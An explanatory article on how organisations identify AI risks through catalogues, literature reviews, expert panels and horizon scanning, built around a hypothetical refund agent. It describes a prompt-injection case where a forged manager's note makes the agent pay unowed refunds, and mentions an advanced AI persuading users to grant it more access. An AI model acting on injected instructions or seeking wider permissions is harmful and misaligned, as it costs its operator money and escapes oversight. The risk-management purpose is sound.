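# Finding the sources of AI risk: catalogues of known risks, published research, expert surveys and horizon scanning

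## What a risk source is and how organisations look for one

Risk identification is the part of risk management in which an organisation finds and describes the risks it faces, before it estimates how likely or serious they are. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have done this for decades, while companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) have started more recently. Without testing a system themselves, these companies can look for risks in four main ways: consulting public catalogues of AI risks, reviewing published research, questioning experts by a set procedure, and scanning for early signs of new developments. These methods overlap a good deal, but they rest on different ideas of where knowledge about risk comes from and tend to miss different risks.

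### Five terms and one example

Most of the vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. The definitions below are from the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), India's word-for-word adoption of the ISO vocabulary. To illustrate them, suppose an online retailer has an AI agent handle its customer-service chats. The agent is a language model that has access to the shop's order records and is allowed to issue refunds without asking staff.

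| Term | ISO definition | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | "effect of uncertainty on objectives" | The retailer wants to pay the refunds it owes and no others, and cannot be sure the agent will do so |
| Risk source | Anything that could create risk, whether by itself or together with other things | The refund permission; the agent's readiness to believe customers; an out-of-date returns policy in its instructions |
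| Hazard | "source of potential harm" | The live link to the payment system, through which money can leave the company |
| Event | "occurrence or change of a particular set of circumstances" | A customer pastes in a forged note from a manager, and the agent refunds a television nobody bought |
| Consequence | "outcome of an event affecting objectives" | The retailer loses the price of the television |

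ISO's definition of risk covers good effects as well as bad ones, so it includes the chance that the agent pleases customers and raises sales. Safety engineers define risk more narrowly, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) gives this definition as a common alternative. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) puts the safety standards ahead of the general ones when discussing frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems.

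The line between a hazard and other risk sources is less settled. ISO adds only that a hazard can be a risk source. Ziosi and colleagues define a hazard more sharply, as a source with an inherent property or state that causes harm once something activates it, such as high voltage or a pathogen. In their account, other sources, such as unclear authority and poor data, create risk through structure, behaviour, information or organisation. By this definition, the payment link is a hazard but the stale returns policy is not. The policy is harmless text until an agent that can pay out money acts on it. An analyst who looks only for hazards will probably inspect the payment link and overlook the policy.

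In the ISO sense, an event can also be something expected that doesn't happen, such as a refund for a faulty kettle that the agent never pays. An event can itself be a risk source. If the customer with the forged note describes the trick on a forum, the first payout leads to hundreds more. Koessler and Schuett observe that a risk source may have sources of its own, and suggest treating such links as intermediate risks. The agent might be credulous because its training rewarded agreeable answers, and it might have been trained that way because of a commercial decision about tone. These causes can be traced back indefinitely, but a sensible place to stop is the last one that somebody in the organisation could change.

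### Where the search sits in risk management

Ziosi and colleagues set out five stages. In planning, an organisation sets the scope and objectives of the exercise and decides how much risk it will accept. In identification, it looks for risk sources, possible events, existing controls and consequences. It then estimates likelihood and severity (analysis), compares the estimates with the risk it said it would accept (evaluation), and reduces whatever is too high (mitigation). ISO's general guidelines (2018) have much the same order under slightly different names, such as "treatment" for mitigation. Those guidelines may change, as ISO had a revision at committee-draft stage in January 2026.

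An invented example shows why the second stage matters so much. The retailer will accept expected losses of £10,000 a year. Its staff identify three sources of loss and estimate that duplicate claims will cost £4,000 a year, the stale policy £2,500 and errors in the order records £1,500. The total is £8,000, so the agent goes live. Nobody thought of forged notes from managers, which will cost another £30,000 a year. The later stages could not have produced the true figure of £38,000, because the analysts estimate losses only from the listed sources and the evaluators compare only that total with the limit. Better testing of the three listed sources would have made the £8,000 estimate more precise, but it would still have left out the forged notes.

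*Risk Identification*, a guide for institutions, states that a risk staff miss at this stage may be left out of all further analysis. The ISO vocabulary similarly notes that residual risk, the risk that remains after treatment, can include risk that nobody identified.

"May" is the right word because the process should repeat. The retailer's accountants would notice refunds climbing and trace the cause, but only after the retailer had lost money. Older industries learned much of what they know this way. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, doubt that frontier AI can rely on it, because some of the possible harms are irreversible or global in scale and leave little chance to try again. That seems correct for the harms they have in mind, such as AI-enabled biological weapons, but the objection is much weaker for refunds.

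### Why general-purpose AI makes the search harder

A safety analyst normally begins with what a product is for. A kettle boils water, so the analyst asks what can go wrong when it does and what a careless owner might do with it. The model inside the refund agent has no single purpose to start from, because the developer's other customers use it to draft contracts, tutor children and write software. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that analysts have to consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses, but they find the methods for doing so immature. They report that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. It also becomes unclear who is responsible for the search. The developer may not know that the refund tool exists, and the retailer may know little about how the developer trained the model, so both can miss a risk source that arises from the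 way the model and the tool interact.

The system's capabilities also change after release. The developer may train the model further, or the retailer may connect it to a new tool. Stelling and colleagues point out that better scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it work in steps and use tools) or a new method of attack can call for new safeguards even when the model stays the same. A list of risk sources that was complete at launch can therefore go out of date.

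AI also has a thinner record of failures than aviation, which has decades of accident investigations. Several public databases record AI incidents, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that many of them depend on voluntary reports and so are skewed towards events that attract attention rather than events that are probable or severe. A database of past incidents also cannot include a kind of failure that has yet to occur.

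### Capability, propensity and affordance

Writers on general-purpose AI often sort the risk sources in and around a model into capabilities (what the model can do), propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (what its access, tools and setting allow it to do). The refund agent can compose a valid payment request (capability), tends to defer to customers who sound sure of themselves (propensity), and has permission to issue refunds with no upper limit (affordance). The loss comes from the combination of all three, so the same model with a £20 refund cap would cost the retailer very little.

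The term "affordance" comes from psychology, where James Gibson used it for the actions that an environment offers a particular creature. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a chair, which affords sitting to a human but climbing to a toddler. AI safety researchers use the word more narrowly. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines affordances as the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to an AI system, such as internet access or the ability to run code or prompt other AI systems. It argues that affordances are good places to intervene because people can assess and change them easily, and that when a task needs one, the operator can still narrow its permissions. However, it adds that a more advanced system might persuade poorly informed users to grant it more affordances.

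Propensities are harder to define and measure. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats them as systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour and measures them by adapting item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. Including propensities alongside capabilities improved predictions of how models would perform. The result concerns success at tasks, so it bears on harm only indirectly, but it suggests that a list of a model's capabilities doesn't fully describe how the model will behave.

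The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to examine all three, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But Ziosi and colleagues find that many frontier companies' safety frameworks concentrate on capabilities and propensities, and give less systematic attention to affordances and the setting in which people use the model. The retailer needs the opposite emphasis, because the uncapped permission is the part it controls.

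### Four ways of looking

The four methods below start from existing or emerging knowledge outside the system being examined. In hazard analysis, by contrast, safety engineers work through one system's design part by part.

An organisation that starts from a catalogue compares a public list of known AI risks with a description of its own system, then keeps the entries that apply and gives reasons for setting the others aside. People who favour this approach think most harms resemble ones already written down. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend taxonomies (sets of categories for sorting risks), partly because they make good input for other techniques. According to Ziosi and colleagues, they also warn that a taxonomy can give a misleading sense of completeness where empirical data are lacking.

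Secondary research means reviewing what others have published, without new experiments or interviews. The reviewer starts with a question and a search strategy and finishes with a set of risks, each tied to the study or argument behind it. This method relies on published experiments, worked-out mechanisms and scenarios that other researchers have had a chance to challenge. Much of the value is in the references, which let readers judge how well supported each risk is.

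Expert elicitation is based on the belief that people who work with these systems know things they have not published. A panel answers fixed questions under rules that limit bias, and the organisers get a list of risks, usually with ratings and some record of disagreement. In a Delphi study, members answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's answers and reasons. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend the Delphi technique but class it under risk analysis, because panels mostly forecast how likely something is. ISO also lists expert opinion as an input to risk identification, so one panel can both identify and analyse risks.

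Horizon scanning is a systematic search for weak signals, the early and ambiguous signs of a possible change. Scanners read widely (news, new papers, incident reports, online forums) and produce a short list of developments to watch, many of which will prove unimportant. One reason to scan is that risks can emerge, change or disappear as circumstances change. ISO recognises this in its guidelines and advises risk managers to use expectations about the future as well as past data.

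### Known, foreseeable and undescribed risks

The methods differ in which risks they can find, so it helps to separate three kinds. A known risk is one that somebody has already recorded, even if the organisation hasn't heard of it. The retailer's forged-note problem, for example, is a known risk if security researchers have described how forged instructions can fool an AI agent. A foreseeable risk may not be on any list, but a competent person could work it out from the system's purpose, powers and setting. An undescribed risk is one that nobody has yet put into words.

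*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a risk source that this kind of advance reasoning can miss. If a language model can take in very long documents, a user can supply knowledge in the conversation that the model did not learn in training, and this could enable it to help someone make a biological weapon. An analyst might overlook this by assuming that the model could help only through what it had learned in training. A list of known risk sources can include this one only after someone has noticed it.

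Catalogues cover little beyond known risks. Published research covers known risks in more depth, along with foreseeable ones that a researcher has argued could arise. Experts can reason about a system or a use that no paper covers yet, so they are stronger on foreseeable risks. Horizon scanning looks furthest beyond known risks, for changes that people have noticed but not yet described as risks. All four methods depend on something that people have already recorded or noticed. To find sources that nobody has recorded or noticed, Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a system without limiting themselves to a set list of risk categories.

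Few AI companies promise to look for new kinds of risk. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies, and every company received between 0% and 10% on such commitments. They scored written commitments, not practice, and Anthropic has since replaced its policy. Still, a company that searches for unknown risks has little obvious reason to leave the search out of its framework, so the low scores probably reflect the companies' priorities to some degree.

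### Catalogues and registers

Risk catalogues are easy to confuse with risk registers. A catalogue is a public list of risks that serves many users, such as the AI Risk Repository, which both Campos and colleagues and Ziosi and colleagues cite. A register lists the risks that a single organisation has identified for itself. A catalogue might have an entry for fraud through manipulation of an AI system, while the retailer's register would have a line about forged manager notes, the missing refund cap, and the chat log in which a member of staff first saw the problem.

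Ziosi and colleagues want a register to record, along with the risks, the scope and assumptions of the search, the methods staff used, and each change between versions. Without this information, a reader can't tell what a missing entry means. If the retailer's register has no entry on leaks of customer addresses, for example, staff may have looked and found nothing, decided the risk did not apply, or never considered it.

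In the middle case, Campos and colleagues would let a developer drop a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and would require the developer to document the decision and the reason for it. Current practice is poor by that standard. Of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed, only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 scored above 10% for explaining what they had left out.

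## Starting from catalogues of known risks

When an organisation starts from a catalogue, other people have already done most of the work of finding risks. The retailer can find out about forged notes without a security researcher on its staff, as long as somebody looks the trick up and notices that it applies.

### Why begin with a list

Starting from a catalogue takes little time or money. One of the longest, the MIT AI Risk Repository, is a free online database maintained by a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It sorts AI risks under 24 headings, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The AI risk repository* that companies use as a checklist in design reviews. A small team could probably go through the headings in an afternoon, whereas an expert panel or a literature review takes weeks.

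A list also helps staff find risks they don't know about, since people working from memory tend to name the ones they have come across before. Soroush Pour, who runs an AI testing company and helped to build the repository, told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that evaluators without such a database can easily miss risks they have never heard of.

Shared wording helps organisations compare their risk assessments. A "privacy" risk can mean that a model leaks personal details from its training data, or it can mean government surveillance. If the retailer and the model's developer each write "privacy: low risk", they may have assessed different risks. Citing the same catalogue entry makes it clear that they mean the same one.

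The best argument for starting from a catalogue is probably that an outsider can check the work. After a brainstorm, an auditor sees only the risks that staff thought of, whereas with a fixed public list the auditor can go through it line by line and ask why the retailer set aside any of the entries. This partly solves the problem of blanks in a risk register, because staff have to write something next to every heading.

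### How the MIT team built its repository

The repository is a database of entries copied from other people's lists of AI risks. The original paper, *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), reported 777 risks from 43 frameworks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) explain the method step by step in the long version of that paper, revised in 2025.

On 4 April 2024 they searched Scopus, a large index of academic papers, and seven preprint servers for English-language documents that combined a term for AI with a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy" and a word such as "risk" or "harm". Following up citations and asking experts brought the total to 17,288 records. To avoid reading every title and abstract, two reviewers used ASReview, a program that learns from their decisions and shows them the records most likely to be relevant first. They stopped once 50 records in a row were irrelevant and some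 other conditions were met. By then they had screened 7,945 records, leaving 9,343 unscreened.

The shortcut nearly made the reviewers miss an important paper. They had named four key papers that the program ought to find, and it placed one of them several thousand records down the queue, which they attributed to a bug. When they switched to a different learning model, the paper appeared within the first two records. They read 91 documents in full and accepted 43. Of those, 21 came from the database search, 13 from following citations and nine from experts, so a keyword search alone would have missed more than half.

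Slattery and colleagues excluded lists that deal with a single sector, place or kind of risk, as well as documents that discuss sources of risk only in abstract terms. A hospital will therefore find little in their catalogue that is specific to medicine, and they advise people in such fields to consult specialist taxonomies too. The team has not reported repeating the full search since 2024. It has relied on suggestions from experts and the public, and by December 2025 it had accepted 31 of the 122 documents proposed.

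From each framework, one team member copied every risk's name and description in the original wording, with a page number. A broad heading ("privacy risks") and a narrower one beneath it count as separate entries. A risk also gets a new entry for each framework that includes it, so the database must contain considerably fewer different risks than entries.

The team sorted the entries using a method called best-fit framework synthesis. They chose an existing taxonomy, tried to place a sample of entries in it, changed the categories where entries did not fit, and repeated this until the categories stopped changing. They did this twice because some frameworks describe how a risk comes about, others describe the harm, and no single scheme could cover both.

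The causal taxonomy grew out of Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 classification of the ways AI could become dangerous. It consists of three questions:

- **Entity:** does a human or an AI system make the decision or take the action that causes the risk?
- **Intent:** is the outcome an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
- **Timing:** does the risk occur before or after deployment, meaning use by the public or by customers?

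Each question has a third answer, "other", for entries that are vague or fit both options. One entry is about threats that a language model could face from the software tools used to build it. The coders chose "other" for entity because either a person or an AI could exploit the tools.

The domain taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm. It began as a six-area taxonomy of language-model risks, published in 2022 by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. Many entries about AI systems that fail or behave unsafely did not fit any of the six areas, so the team added a seventh. The percentages below show what share of the 65 frameworks in the 2025 version mention each domain.

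| Domain | Subdomains | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 70% |
| 2. Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security weaknesses and attacks | 68% |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared reality | 46% |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 71% |
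| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency | 49% |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentrated power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 76% |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 75% |

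### One risk, coded both ways

Suppose a framework contained this entry: "A customer uses a forged manager's note to make a shopping agent pay a refund that isn't owed." Under the causal taxonomy, the entry is human (entity), intentional (intent) and post-deployment (timing). The domain is less clear, because the entry could go under fraud (domain 4) or security attacks (domain 2), and the team's rule was to pick the single most relevant place. Security attacks seems the better fit because the customer is cheating the AI, whereas the fraud subdomain covers people who use AI to cheat others.

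If the framework's author had instead written "The agent pays refunds on the strength of forged documents", the event would be the same. But the coders would have recorded the entity as AI and the intent as unintentional, and placed the entry under lack of robustness in domain 7. They worked from the wording and tried not to guess what an author meant. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of this rule. Authors who wrote about biased models often held the developers responsible, but where the text read "the model generates", the coders recorded an AI cause.

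These two codings of the refund risk are also the two most common combinations in the 2025 database. Intentional human acts after deployment make up 18% of entries, and unintentional AI acts after deployment make up 15%. In the 2026 version, coders attributed 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. That split must partly reflect how authors phrase their sentences, so it is weak evidence about what causes harm.

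One person coded each entry, although the team discussed some of the difficult ones. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way. A user looking for everything relevant to forged notes should therefore search under security, fraud and robustness.

### How much a single framework leaves out

The repository also lets its makers measure how much of the combined list each framework covers.

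| Version | Frameworks | Entries | Average coverage | Widest coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 43 | 777 | 34% of 23 subdomains | 70% |
| 2025 | 65 | 1,612 | 8 of 24 subdomains (33%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| 2026 | 74 | 1,725 | 8 of 24 subdomains (33%) | 20 of 24 (83%) |

The 2024 coverage figures come from MIT CSAIL, which also reported that nearly a quarter of the frameworks covered less than 20% of the subdomains. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) gives rounded counts of the entries added in each release. These sum to about 1,870, more than the published total of 1,725, so the totals in the table are safer to use.

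The number of entries more than doubled while average coverage stayed at about a third. A company that works carefully through one published framework can therefore expect to miss most of the headings that other authors included, which is a good reason to use a merged catalogue.

Some frameworks are narrow on purpose. One added in 2025, by Hammond and colleagues, covers only risks from several AI agents interacting, so its low coverage is not a flaw. More importantly, the team scored the frameworks against 24 subdomains drawn from those same frameworks, so a risk that all 74 overlooked would not lower any framework's score. The percentages show how much published lists differ from one another. Other evidence, such as records of AI incidents, is needed to show how well the lists match the harms that occur.

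### Four catalogues made for other purposes

Many organisations will want something shorter or more specialised than the MIT database. AIR, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, draws its categories from government and company policies. IBM's AI Risk Atlas covers foundation models, which are general-purpose models that companies adapt to many uses. The other two catalogues cover security. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes a top-ten list, and MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, publishes a catalogue of attacks called ATLAS. The table gives the dates of the editions that Ziosi and colleagues cited in February 2026, and some catalogues may have changed since.

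| Catalogue | Maker | Unit listed | Likely user | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | Zeng and colleagues | Category of risk found in policies | Compliance staff | 2024 |
| AI Risk Atlas | IBM | Risk, grouped by where it originates | Organisations building on someone else's model | 2025 |
| Top 10 | OWASP | Leading risk, with mitigations | Software developers | 2025 |
| ATLAS | MITRE | Tactic for attacking an AI system | Security teams | Undated |

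The purpose of a catalogue affects what it leaves out. In the 2025 coding by Slattery and colleagues, AIR covers 11 of the 24 subdomains and has nothing under misinformation or under AI system safety, failures and limitations. That may be because policies mostly forbid certain uses of a model and give less coverage to models that fail on their own. The IBM catalogue covers 16 subdomains, but not cyberattacks and weapons, dangerous capabilities, or AI that pursues its own goals. Neither OWASP's list nor MITRE ATLAS is among the 65 frameworks, which fits the rule excluding lists confined to one kind of risk.

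The retailer could use several of these catalogues for different questions. MITRE ATLAS should help its security staff understand how an attacker would try to fool the agent. It will not help with the out-of-date returns policy, because an agent following old instructions is not under attack. For that problem, the retailer needs a catalogue that also covers ordinary errors, such as IBM's or MIT's.

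Format also matters if software will do some of the searching. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* that IBM has encoded its atlas so that software can interpret the categories and the links between them. MIT publishes spreadsheets, which are easy for people to filter but lack that structure. Golpayegani and colleagues also list "agentic" as one of the atlas's five groups, alongside training data, inference, output and non-technical risks. The agentic group could be the most useful one for a retailer with an AI agent. It may be a recent addition, because an IBM paper from 2025 mentions only the other four.

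### From a long catalogue to one use

A catalogue covers every use of AI, so the retailer has to pick out the risks that apply to the one use it has in mind. It could go through the 24 MIT headings by hand. It would keep security attacks, loss of privacy (the agent can read order records), false information (the stale policy) and unequal performance across groups (the agent may handle complaints less well in some languages). It could set aside weapons, noting that the agent has access only to orders and refunds. This is quick, but the staff doing it must understand what each heading means.

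Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM Research (2025) propose a more systematic filter in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*. They start from the premise that a model's use determines which risks matter. False statements are a serious problem in a legal contract summary but may not matter at all when brainstorming a short story. They argue that existing catalogues define risks well but give users little guidance on choosing among them.

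Their method first divides an AI system into six parts: the use case (a broad field such as hiring), the specific use, the context, the data, the model and the prompt. Different people know about different parts, and at different times. A product manager can describe the users before anyone has chosen a model, but only a data scientist who has read the model's documentation can say whether its developer screened the training data. The method therefore assigns each risk to the parts that cause it and to the stage when somebody can judge it.

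To try this out, they took five risks from IBM's atlas: false output (hallucination), toxic output, prompt injection, personal information in data, and restrictions on how a customer may use the model. Prompt injection means slipping instructions into a model's input to change its behaviour, as the forged note does. A panel of five AI risk researchers, one of them an author of the paper, wrote down 14 conditions under which the risks might apply, between one and five for each risk. The team then turned the conditions into plain questions, grouped into three questionnaires for the stages of defining the use, acquiring the model and building the system.

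Their worked example is an agent that answers questions in a tourist attraction's visitor centre. The panel's condition for prompt injection was that a malicious user can prompt the model. One question in the first questionnaire is whether the input will include content from people. Visitors will type questions and see the answers, and some of them might be malicious, so the method flags prompt injection as a potential risk. For toxic output, a data scientist checks whether the developer screened the training data and dealt with anything it found. If the documentation doesn't cover this, Piorkowski and colleagues would still flag the risk, because nothing shows that it is absent, but they leave the final rule to each organisation.

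Reviewers then decide whether each flagged risk is relevant, using answers to open-ended questions about who will use the system, whom it will affect and what larger process it belongs to. Some of these answers can be reused in later projects. If the retailer uses the same model to write product descriptions, it can keep its answers about the model and redo only those about the use and the context.

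The filter would handle the refund agent in much the same way. It would flag prompt injection, because customers can write to the agent and see its replies, and some of them are dishonest. The agent can also pay out any sum without approval, which is more important, but this would come up only if someone mentioned it when answering the open question about the model's role in the larger system. The filter would lead the retailer to the right catalogue entry, but a reviewer would still have to connect that entry to the missing refund cap.

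This design is at an early stage, and there is little evidence for it. Piorkowski and colleagues demonstrate it on a handful of risks and report no trial with ordinary users. At their rate of 2.8 conditions per risk, a catalogue of 60 risks would need about 170 conditions, which is feasible for a company like IBM but a lot for a retailer to write for itself. They also leave out risks that don't belong to any part of the system, such as effects on jobs and the environment, and say that these need a separate method. If the refund agent replaces half of the retailer's customer-service staff, the questionnaires will not cover those job losses, whereas the MIT checklist has a heading for them.

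### What a good register entry looks like

After filtering, the retailer has to rewrite each flagged entry for its own risk register, because nobody can fix "prompt injection" in the abstract. An invented entry for the refund agent shows how the details that Ziosi and colleagues ask for might look.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A customer pastes in a forged manager's note and the agent pays a refund that nobody is owed |
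| Risk sources | No upper limit on refunds; the agent's tendency to believe confident customers |
| Scope | The agent in web chat, in English, with the refund tool switched on; the telephone line is not included |
| Assumptions | Order records are accurate; customers cannot change them |
| Method | Checklist of MIT subdomains (December 2025 version), then IBM's entry on prompt injection, then a search of chat logs |
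| Version | 1.2: added the missing refund limit after staff read a suspicious chat |

A later reader can use the scope and assumptions to decide when to reopen the entry. If the retailer launches a French version or lets customers edit their orders, the reader can see that the old search did not cover the change. The method field should also name the catalogue's version, since "checked against the MIT repository" could mean the 777 entries of 2024 or the 1,725 of 2026.

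When staff set an entry aside, they also need to record why, and what change would prompt a review. For weapons, they might write: "Not applicable while the agent answers only questions about orders. Review if we widen its topics."

### Where catalogues can mislead

Koessler and Schuett warn about a false sense of completeness, which a database with 1,725 entries can easily create. The MIT database can be no better than the documents behind it, and Slattery and colleagues note that if their sources overlooked a risk, they probably did too. Of the 65 frameworks in the 2025 version, only eight defined "risk" explicitly and 25 did not describe their methods in any detail. Defenders of catalogues can reply that staff who skip the checklist will miss even more, so they should use it and then keep searching. That seems right, provided the retailer's procedure requires another step. A simple one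 is to ask every reviewer for at least one risk that has no catalogue entry.

The seven MIT domains overlap. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could go under misinformation or misuse. This matters little to someone looking for risks, who has two chances to find the same one. The overlap is a bigger problem when people count the risks in each category, because the totals depend on where coders put the ambiguous cases.

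Entries also differ greatly in scope. Some are as broad as damage to political and economic institutions, which the MIT coders found too vague to classify, while others describe one way a model leaks data. Slattery and colleagues add that the database does not separate steps on the way to harm, such as a poorly trained model, from the harm itself. In ISO's terms, it mixes risk sources with consequences. If the retailer copied "poor data" and "false information" into its register as two risks, it might count the same loss twice, because the stale policy causes the false answers. The remedy is to treat each entry as a prompt, and to write out the source, the event and the consequence before adding anything to the register.

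Lag is harder to fix, and it makes catalogues weakest on the newest systems. A risk enters the MIT repository only after somebody notices it, a framework's author includes it, and the MIT team finds the framework. The repository's 2024 taxonomy had 23 subdomains, but none for risks from interactions between AI agents. The team added one in 2025, and in the 2026 version only 7% of frameworks covered these risks. Slattery and colleagues observe that most frameworks still focus more on language models than on agents. The MIT team accepts suggestions through a public form, but its last two releases were eight months apart, and in October 2026 Golpayegani and colleagues were still citing the total of 1,725.

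The last problem is that people can mistake a risk's share of the entries for its importance. Toxic content accounts for 8% of the entries in the 2025 version and competition between AI developers for 1%, but these figures show only what authors chose to write about. Slattery and colleagues state that the database does not record how likely or severe a risk is, yet their article suggests that regulators could use the shares of risks that the coders attributed to humans and to AI systems to target their measures. That does not follow, because a category with more entries does not necessarily cause more harm.

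The counts are more useful for spotting neglected topics, and the article also uses them this way when it points to AI welfare, which appears in 3% of frameworks. Ratings of importance have to come from another source, such as a Delphi study of 272 experts. For fraud against its own agent, the retailer can also look at its refund accounts.

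## Starting from published research

The retailer's checklist now has one line for attacks on its agent and another for false information, but it doesn't cover why such failures happen or how staff would notice one. Someone has to read the research behind the catalogue to find that out.

Suppose the refund agent also has a smaller fault and wrongly refuses to refund £3 postage charges. A catalogue would list this under poor reliability, with no further detail. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) quotes an article by the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha on what she calls the threshold problem. People tend to let a harm go, even if they know about it, when it seems too small to each of them to be worth the trouble of challenging. A retailer that has read this will not take a lack of complaints as proof that the agent works, and will check a sample of refused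 refunds each month. The catalogue entry alone would give it no reason to do so.

Reviewers can also distinguish between harms that thousands of people have suffered and hypothetical ones, which a catalogue may list in the same format. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-enabled scams and fraud as well documented, but adds that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. The retailer can conclude that it should include fraud in its risk register and be wary of any precise figure for how often fraud happens.

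### How a systematic review works

In a systematic review, reviewers set and publish rules for finding and selecting documents so that others can check or repeat the work. Uuk and colleagues published their search terms, a list of the papers they rejected and many of the quotations they worked from, so readers can follow their work step by step.

They began by asking how the academic literature characterises systemic risks from AI. They took the term "systemic risk" from the European Union's AI Act, where it roughly means a large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The question is about what scholars have written, not whether they are right.

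Uuk and colleagues then tested two versions of their search terms in May 2024. The looser one accepted any document that contained a term for AI and pairs of words such as "systemic" and "risk", even if the words were far apart. The stricter one required a phrase such as "systemic risk" or "societal impact". They checked up to 200 titles per search from each of three databases, newest first, because they did not know how the databases ranked documents by relevance. About 13% of the titles from the loose search were relevant, against 25% from the strict one, so they chose the strict one. It wasted less of their time, but these percentages don't show that it missed fewer relevant documents. The loose search should in principle have found nearly everything the strict one did, and more, because a document with the phrase "systemic risk" also contains both words.

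The strict search produced 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers each screened every title and abstract independently and settled disagreements by discussion. At a minute per document, the screening would take each of them about 24 hours. They read the remaining 112 documents more closely and kept 86.

They published their reasons for rejecting papers, so readers can question those reasons. For example, they dropped "Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence" for not discussing risks. That decision seems doubtful, because a paper about how AI systems fail when several of them interact sounds like a good place to look for sources of risk.

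The last two steps are extraction, in which reviewers copy the relevant passages, and coding, in which they sort the passages into categories. For example, Smuha writes that it can be "difficult to demonstrate" societal harm and to establish what caused it, and calls this the knowledge gap problem. Uuk and colleagues copied this passage into a table of quotations. Their list of risk sources has a matching entry, "complexity-induced knowledge gap", in which they keep both of Smuha's points and attribute them to the complexity of AI systems.

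### Thirteen kinds of risk and fifty sources

The 86 papers yielded 13 categories of systemic risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. Most of these are too large for a retailer to do much about. The accompanying list of 50 contributing sources is more useful to a retailer, because some of them also operate on a small scale.

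| Source of risk | What it means | How it could affect the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | People trust AI output without checking it enough | Staff stop reading the refund log |
| Algorithmic monoculture | A few models dominate, so one failure spreads widely | A trick that works on one shop's agent works on many |
| Dependency on providers | Users have no ready alternative to a supplier | The retailer cannot drop a faulty model without closing its chat service |
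| Conflicting objectives in design | Designers or operators have goals that compromise safety | The agent must please customers and also protect the company's money |
| Limitations in adversarial robustness | Users can manipulate a model through its inputs | A forged manager's note produces a refund |

Other entries range from the energy that AI training consumes to arms races between developers. A related entry, on platforms that many users share, closely follows a passage in a paper about farming. The paper warned that a few common machine-learning platforms could become central points of failure, which attackers could exploit to cause disproportionate harm. The same problem applies to an online shop, whose staff would be unlikely to read a paper on agriculture.

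The count of 50 is less reliable than it looks. "AI objectives misaligned with human intentions" and "indifference to human values" have almost the same description. At least three entries, including the one on the knowledge gap, closely follow passages in Smuha's article, so they may be one scholar's analysis split into separate entries. The threshold problem, which was so useful for the £3 refunds, has no entry of its own.

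Uuk and colleagues call the list a first version. They searched systematically but read the 86 papers quickly, and they planned a more thorough round of coding. They also took no position on how plausible any of the risks are. A reader who wants to know how good the evidence is therefore has to go back to the papers.

### Scoping reviews and quick scans

A scoping review maps the literature on a broad topic, usually without grading the quality of each study. The taxonomy is close to a scoping review, although its creators call it systematic. A systematic review in the stricter sense addresses a narrower question, such as how often forged documents fool shopping agents, and assesses each study's methods before combining the results.

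A quick evidence scan gives up some completeness to save time. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, did one before designing a tool for reporting the risks of AI models. They found 326 articles published since 2019 in one digital library. After removing short pieces and screening the rest, they had six, and they added two unpublished papers from another search. They said they wanted a few good papers rather than an exhaustive set.

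The retailer should probably start with a quick scan of this kind for each of its two or three most worrying risks. A full review makes more sense for a regulator or a catalogue maker, whose work many others will reuse. The retailer should record which method it used in the method field of its register, because finding nothing in eight papers is much weaker evidence than finding nothing in 1,452.

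### How the International AI Safety Report is made

Another option is to use an existing review, such as the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. Its second edition runs to about 220 pages. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and more than 30 people write it. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior advisers, to companies and civil-society groups, and to a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers decide which comments to accept.

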